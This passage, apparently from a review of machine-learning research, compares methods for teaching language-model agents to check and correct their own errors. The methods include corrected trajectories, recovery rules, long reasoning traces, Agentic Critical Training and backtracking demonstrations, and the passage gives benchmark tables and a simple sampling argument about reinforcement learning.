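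The advantage was smaller with other starting models. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 0.657 to 0.670 and Mistral-7B's from 0.583 to 0.589. Both models did worse on SciWorld than after training on expert trajectories alone.

Masking also had mixed results. It raised the reward on unfamiliar SciWorld tasks from 0.576 to 0.660 but lowered it on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 0.816 to 0.716. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions, so a model that has also trained on them may explore more. The teacher's judgement also limits the method, because it can flag good steps, miss bad ones or propose a poor correction. The researchers therefore discarded trajectories with many flagged errors, which also removed some cases where the student needed the most help.

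### Recovery rules from many failed attempts

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, collected mistakes on a much larger scale. They built 557 simulated environments from descriptions of real online tools, and made some tool calls fail with errors, such as timeouts, taken from a record of 24,510 real errors. Nine models attempted every task. Another model then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, found the first wrong step in the failed one, and wrote rules for recovery. This produced 1,170 rules, each tied to one environment.

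The model to be trained, Qwen3-8B, uses these rules to write three kinds of demonstration:

- For self-reflection, the program restores the environment to the point of the first wrong turn and adds the rule to the history. The model continues, and the program removes the rule before training.
- For a fresh start, the model begins the task again with the rule in its input. The program removes the rule here as well.
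- For correction by a user, a simulated user turns the rule into an ordinary message after the wrong turn. The message stays in the training data, because a real user could have written it.

In each case, the program keeps only the continuations that complete the task. The model trains on these together with its own successful attempts. It then goes through reinforcement learning in which some tool calls fail.

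The trained model averaged 58.6 on five tests of tool use. Qwen3-8B averaged 40.2 before training, and the best competing method that started from Qwen3-8B averaged 53.6. On AgentNoiseBench, which disturbs the tools' output and the users' messages, the trained model scored 29.1, compared with 12.3 before training and 25.9 for the best competitor.

Removing the self-reflection data lowered the score on one half of AgentNoiseBench from 45.9 to 41.3 and on the other from 12.3 to 8.9. Removing either of the other two kinds of demonstration lowered the scores less. All three kinds therefore seem to contribute, but no variant was trained only on successful attempts, so the comparison does not show how much it helps to add recovery data to the same amount of ordinary successful data.

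The self-reflection data is also less like recovery than its name suggests, for two reasons. The failed attempts come from all nine models, so many of the mistakes are not the student's own. And the program restores the environment to its state before the wrong action, so the example may teach the model to choose better at that point more than to undo damage. Wu, Ma and colleagues trained phone agents on both kinds of correction.

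The hidden rules also carry some risk. A model given a rule may get past an error without diagnosing it, as Qiu and Agarwal's models often did when given a worked solution. But a general rule reveals much less than a solution, and the later reinforcement learning uses attempts that the model writes without any rule.

### Long traces as a source of corrections

Developers may not need to construct mistakes if they train on the complete reasoning of a model that already corrects itself. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of demonstration using the same training loss. They collected 20,480 maths problems with correct solutions by the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. One dataset contained the model's long reasoning followed by a short write-up, and another contained only the write-up. A third contained long reasoning about the number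 game Countdown.

The results for the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base were:

| Training data | AIME24 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (science) | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Maths, long reasoning and write-up | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% |
| Maths, write-up only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 69.1% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 65.4% |

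Fine-tuning on reasoning about a simple number game improved the model's performance on competition mathematics far more than fine-tuning on thousands of clean solutions to maths problems did. The game could hardly have taught the model the mathematics, so it probably taught it to try an approach, check it and go back if necessary. Fine-tuning on the clean solutions worked better for broad knowledge and following instructions, where backtracking helps less.

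The training method also mattered, but less than the data. With the same number of updates, one pass through the long maths reasoning gave 48.0 per cent on AIME24, while eight passes through an eighth of the examples gave 61.7 per cent. Even the single pass did far better than eight passes through the write-ups. Short runs can also make long reasoning look harmful, because performance on several tests outside mathematics fell at first and recovered only with further training. As it recovered, correct answers contained more self-verification.

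This comparison shows that the content of the demonstrations can matter more than how long the model trains on them. It doesn't isolate the effect of corrections, though, because removing the long reasoning also removes plans, intermediate calculations and most of the length. A sharper experiment would be to delete only the abandoned attempts and their corrections, then train another copy of the model on the result.

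Long reasoning did not help every model equally. InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker pretrained model despite its size, scored 2.3 per cent on AIME24 after training on the Countdown data and 5.0 per cent after training on the maths write-ups. Ren and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to copy the length of the reasoning without learning when to check or go back. This may be another reason planted errors failed in Wu, Kapur and colleagues' experiment. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and writing "Ah! I made a mistake" before repeating the mistake is what we would expect from a model that had copied only the form of a correction.

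## Rewarding good judgement before and after imitation

Demonstrations with corrections still train a model to copy prewritten text. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the model for reaching the right judgement, whatever reasoning it writes on the way. Liu and colleagues do this before imitation begins, in a method called Agentic Critical Training (ACT).

### Choosing between two actions

ACT reuses the demonstrations that imitation fine-tuning needs anyway. At each step of an expert trajectory, the untrained model proposes its own action. If that action differs from the expert's, the two form a pair. In the calendar example, the expert opens Planner, and the untrained model might propose Calendar. The model then receives the task, the recent history and both actions in random order, and must reason about which action is better and name it.

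A program gives a reward of 1 for naming the expert's action and 0.1 for naming another action that the environment allows. It subtracts 0.5 if the answer isn't in the required format. GRPO then makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The program doesn't score the reasoning, so the model can develop any reasoning that leads it to choose the expert's action. The method assumes that the expert's action is better than the alternative. When the two are equally good, the model learns an arbitrary preference.

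After this stage, the model goes through ordinary imitation fine-tuning on the expert's actions, and optionally through reinforcement learning on whole tasks. In use, it writes one action at a time and is never given a pair.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, use similar comparisons to produce text for the model to copy. They carry out both the expert's action and the model's alternatives, and record what happens. The model then sees all the results and writes a monologue that justifies the expert's choice. In one example from an online shop, it explains that a red shirt has the right colour but exceeds the budget of 20 dollars, so a blue shirt for 15 dollars is better. Training minimises

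L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(c, a | s)

where s is the situation, c is the monologue and a is the expert's action. The trained model has to produce the monologue from s alone, although its writer knew the right action and the results of the alternatives.

Training on reflections of this kind can still help. It beat imitation alone by 0.6 to 15 points in all 24 combinations of three models and eight environments. Seeing the results of the actions seems important. With imitation alone, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 80.5 per cent of ALFWorld's household tasks. Training on its justifications of the expert's actions, written without seeing any alternatives or their results, lowered this to 74.2 per cent. Training on reflections that took the results into account raised it to 85.2 per cent.

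### Results with two models

Liu and colleagues compared ACT with their own implementation of Zhang and colleagues' reflection method and with SAND and Agent-R, which also train a model to copy extra text. SAND adds critiques of several candidate actions, and Agent-R adds trajectories in which the model departs from the expert's path, reflects and returns to it. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen3-8B and the second is for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for ScienceWorld, which is scored from 0 to 100.

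| Training | ALFWorld, familiar kinds of task | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 85.71 / 62.62 | 79.85 / 56.97 | 28.00 / 12.87 | 21.94 / 8.10 |
| Early Experience (reflections) | 86.43 / 42.62 | 79.10 / 35.32 | 30.93 / 13.27 | 22.82 / 8.97 |
| SAND | 85.71 / 36.91 | 83.09 / 28.11 | 20.27 / 7.00 | 29.41 / 8.11 |
| Agent-R | 87.86 / 66.43 | 81.09 / 63.93 | 24.07 / 13.40 | 16.95 / 9.25 |
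| ACT, then imitation | 89.76 / 74.52 | 83.58 / 67.41 | 32.00 / 14.80 | 32.85 / 10.40 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.28 / 81.67 | 90.80 / 77.11 | 39.53 / 23.40 | 30.52 / 12.44 |
| ACT, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 96.19 / 87.14 | 91.54 / 83.83 | 42.80 / 24.13 | 34.63 / 21.67 |

Adding ACT before imitation improved all eight results, and adding it to the sequence with reinforcement learning also improved all eight. Some of the gains are small. Qwen completed five more of the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, a rise from 79.85 to 83.58 per cent. Olmo completed 14 more, but its results after imitation alone had a standard deviation of 9.3 points between evaluation runs. Qwen's gain on ScienceWorld is more reliable, because its score rose by half and varied little between runs.

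Training Olmo to copy reflections lowered its success on familiar ALFWorld tasks by 20 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues found gains with every model they tried. Olmo's weak starting performance does not explain the difference. It completed about 12 per cent of these tasks before training, but Llama-3.2-3B completed only 8.6 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' tests and still benefited from reflections.

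### Is it the reward or the extra data?

ACT adds both training time and examples of inferior actions, and either could produce the gains. To test the effect of training time, Liu and colleagues doubled Qwen's imitation training to match the combined length of imitation and ACT. Qwen's ScienceWorld score stayed at 22.01, below ACT's 32.85, and its success rate on unseen ALFWorld tasks was 79.11 per cent. On WebShop, however, the longer imitation training reached 31.40 per cent, which removed most of ACT's advantage there.

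To test the second possibility, they kept the pairs and changed how Qwen learned from them. Each version below then went through the same imitation and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the expert's action relative to the alternative, without any written reasoning.

| First stage | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
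|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.28 | 90.80 | 39.53 | 30.52 |
| Imitating the right choice in each pair | 94.76 | 92.78 | 37.73 | 30.10 |
| DPO | 93.57 | 90.05 | 41.40 | 33.56 |
| ACT without the instruction to reason | 94.52 | 92.54 | 38.47 | 28.12 |
| ACT | 96.19 | 91.54 | 42.80 | 34.63 |

On WebShop and ScienceWorld, imitating the right choices did not help, so exposure to the pairs is not enough by itself. DPO achieved much of ACT's gain on both, which suggests that learning to reject the worse action matters, with or without reinforcement learning. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, imitating the right choices did best, but it beat ACT by fewer than two tasks.

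### Judging an action is not recovering from one

ACT trains the model to compare two possible actions before taking either. The situations in which it compares them come from successful expert trajectories, so the model gets little or no practice dealing with the consequences of its own mistakes. The training may therefore help the model avoid errors without improving its ability to repair them. Liu and colleagues did not measure recovery directly.

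The paper does include an example from ALFWorld. A model trained by imitation alone tried to put a cloth in a cabinet, failed, and repeated the same command more than 30 times. A model trained with the full sequence failed three times to use or put down a spoon at a table, then identified its location as the sink and went to the table. These are single attempts at different tasks. The second model had also been through reinforcement learning on whole tasks, where it could encounter its own failures, so ACT may not have contributed to the recovery.

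A test with planted reasoning comes closer to measuring self-checking. Liu and colleagues took 400 new pairs from ALFWorld and inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the inferior action into the model's own reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B then chose the expert's action in 2.25 per cent of cases, compared with 50.75 per cent for the model trained with ACT. Without the planted argument, the figures were 45.00 and 86.50 per cent. ACT made the model much more resistant to an error in its own text, at least when the question had the same form as in training. They ran this test before the imitation stage, so it does not show whether the resistance survives imitation.

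### What imitation did to general reasoning

Liu and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen3-8B trained only on household tasks on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, without an instruction to reason | 78.60% | 42.93% |
| Before training, with an instruction to reason | 86.93% | 51.52% |
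| Imitation alone | 87.00% | 44.61% |
| Early Experience (reflections) | 86.86% | 51.85% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 87.07% | 52.36% |
| ACT alone | 87.73% | 53.37% |

Imitation alone lowered the model's score by 6.91 points on the science questions but did not lower it on the maths problems, so it did not damage reasoning in general. The science score fell almost to what the original model scored without being told to reason. Training on reflections avoided the drop, which suggests that demonstrations with little reasoning caused it. ACT's result is the highest, but the table includes no model trained with ACT and then imitation, so it is not evidence that ACT protects a model from the damage.

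The damage can appear as long, inconclusive reasoning rather than too little checking. On one physics question, the model trained by imitation wrote 37,924 characters, switched between contradictory estimates and guessed wrong. The ACT model answered correctly in 10,669 characters.

Zhang and colleagues saw a larger loss when they forced models to reason at length before acting. Before any training on the tasks, forced reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's success on ALFWorld from 25.0 to 28.4 per cent. After the model had learned to imitate trajectories without reasoning, forced reasoning cut its success from 80.5 to 25.8 per cent. This training had taught the model to act immediately, so the result doesn't show whether it had lost the ability to reason or was disrupted by the unfamiliar format.

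Reinforcement learning after imitation brought the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, back to 52.36 per cent, although this training, like the imitation training, consisted of household tasks. These tasks could hardly have taught the model science, so it must still have had most of what it needed to answer the questions. Self-checking might return in the same way.

### Why a check must occur before training can reward it

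If imitation has made checking very rare, few attempts contain a check, and reinforcement learning has little to strengthen.

The two-option model used earlier for imitation shows the size of the problem. Suppose that the model checks its work in a share p of its attempts, and that an attempt succeeds with probability r₁ if it includes a check and r₀ if it does not. The average reward is

J = p · r₁ + (1 − p) · r₀

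and its slope with respect to the model's score for checking is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

When the probability of checking, p, is small, each update raises it only slightly, however useful a check is. With step size η, each update lowers 1/p by about 2η(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the chances of success with and without a check. Each imitation update raised 1/p by about 2η. If η is 0.5 and a check raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent, 1/p falls by about 0.2 per update, compared with a rise of about 1 under imitation, so regaining the habit of checking takes about five times as many updates as losing it.

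| Share of attempts with a check | Groups of eight attempts with at least one check | Updates needed to return to 5% (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 900 |
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 9,900 |

The update counts use the average over all possible attempts and leave out GRPO's rescaling of rewards. Real training uses sampled attempts, and in the last row only about one group in 250 contains a check. If checking does not improve results, r₁ − r₀ is zero and training never restores checking.

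### Demonstrations with and without backtracking

If the argument is right, error-free demonstrations should limit what later reinforcement learning can achieve, as Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiments already suggested. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, tested this with three kinds of puzzle, including Arc-1D, in which the solver has to work out the rule that transforms one row of numbers into another. They used programs to write solutions with a fixed number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the solution takes a wrong branch, returns to the last valid point and continues correctly. They fine-tuned three chat models on these solutions and then trained them with reinforcement learning.

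| Puzzle and backtracks per demonstration | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, none | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown, one | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown, two | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Countdown, three | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, none | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku, one | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Sudoku, five | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku, ten | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |
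| Arc-1D, none | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Arc-1D, one | 86.9% | 92.1% | 85.3% |

On Countdown and Sudoku, reinforcement learning did not make up for the missing backtracks. With one backtrack per demonstration instead of none, all three models ended at least 20 points higher on Countdown. On Arc-1D, where a solver needs little search, error-free demonstrations worked best. Even on Countdown, both Qwen models did worse with three backtracks per solution than with none. The two scores of zero on Sudoku show how unstable this training can be.

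These figures measure final accuracy, not how many errors the model repaired. Solutions with backtracks are also longer and show more of the search, so they may help for reasons other than teaching error repair. But the form of the text is not enough, because when Cai and colleagues paired the best backtracking solutions with the wrong puzzles, later reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing.

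Reinforcement learning without demonstrations illustrates the sampling argument more directly. Qwen2.5-3B solved no Sudoku puzzles before training, so there were no correct solutions to reinforce, and its reward stalled at 0.1, the amount given for a correctly formatted answer. On most of the other puzzles, this training improved the model's results but produced solutions without backtracking.

### Fewer kinds of solution

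If reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model already does, it should reduce the variety of its solutions. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 solutions per competition problem from each of several public models, grouped similar texts together and counted the groups. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the average numbers of distinct right and wrong solutions per problem were:

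| Model | AIME24, right | AIME24, wrong | AIME25, right | AIME25, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| After imitation | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| After imitation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Reinforcement learning mainly removed wrong solutions, and in three of the four comparisons it removed right ones too. New kinds of right solution came from imitation, but some of that increase reflects higher accuracy, because a model that is right more often has more right solutions to group. The models also come from different developers, who trained them on different data.

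Imitation here means training on the long traces of reasoning models, which include doubts and corrections, so the result doesn't support using error-free demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues also mapped how solutions move between similar sentences. Both imitation and reinforcement learning produced more loops, which they interpret as backtracking and verification. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase such behaviour without demonstrations when the pretrained model already shows some of it, although a loop can also be just repetition.

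### When reinforcement learning can restore what imitation took

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that reinforcement learning can teach a model to backtrack from its own dead ends. They represent the model as a walker in a simple maze, where a fork leads to several corridors, each divided into stages crossed by parallel paths. After pretraining, the walker chooses at random among the available paths. Imitating shortest routes teaches it to walk steadily forward but doesn't change its choices on the way back, because no shortest route includes them. When it tries to leave a wrong corridor, it keeps turning around before it gets back to the fork.

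The walker trained by imitation needs a number of steps proportional to W · L^K to find a target, while the one trained by reinforcement learning needs a number proportional to W · K. In a simulation with 15 corridors, 15 stages and 5 parallel paths, the walker trained by reinforcement learning took about 900 steps. With the same settings, the factor L^K alone is about 30 billion for the walker trained by imitation.

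Unlike a language model, the walker in this maze has separate parameters for every situation, so imitation does not weaken its backtracking. Wei and Kim also start reinforcement learning from the pretrained walker, which turns back often enough for training to reward it. The proof therefore doesn't cover a model in which imitation has made backtracking rare.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that as imitation continued, models lost some of their ability to handle tasks unlike those in training. Reinforcement learning then restored much of this ability, but only within a certain range, and it rarely took the models beyond their best point during imitation. Stopping imitation earlier might avoid part of the loss, but accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites a finding that high accuracy after imitation does not ensure high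 accuracy after reinforcement learning. Counting the errors that models correct before imitation, after it and after reinforcement learning would show whether self-checking also declines and then recovers.
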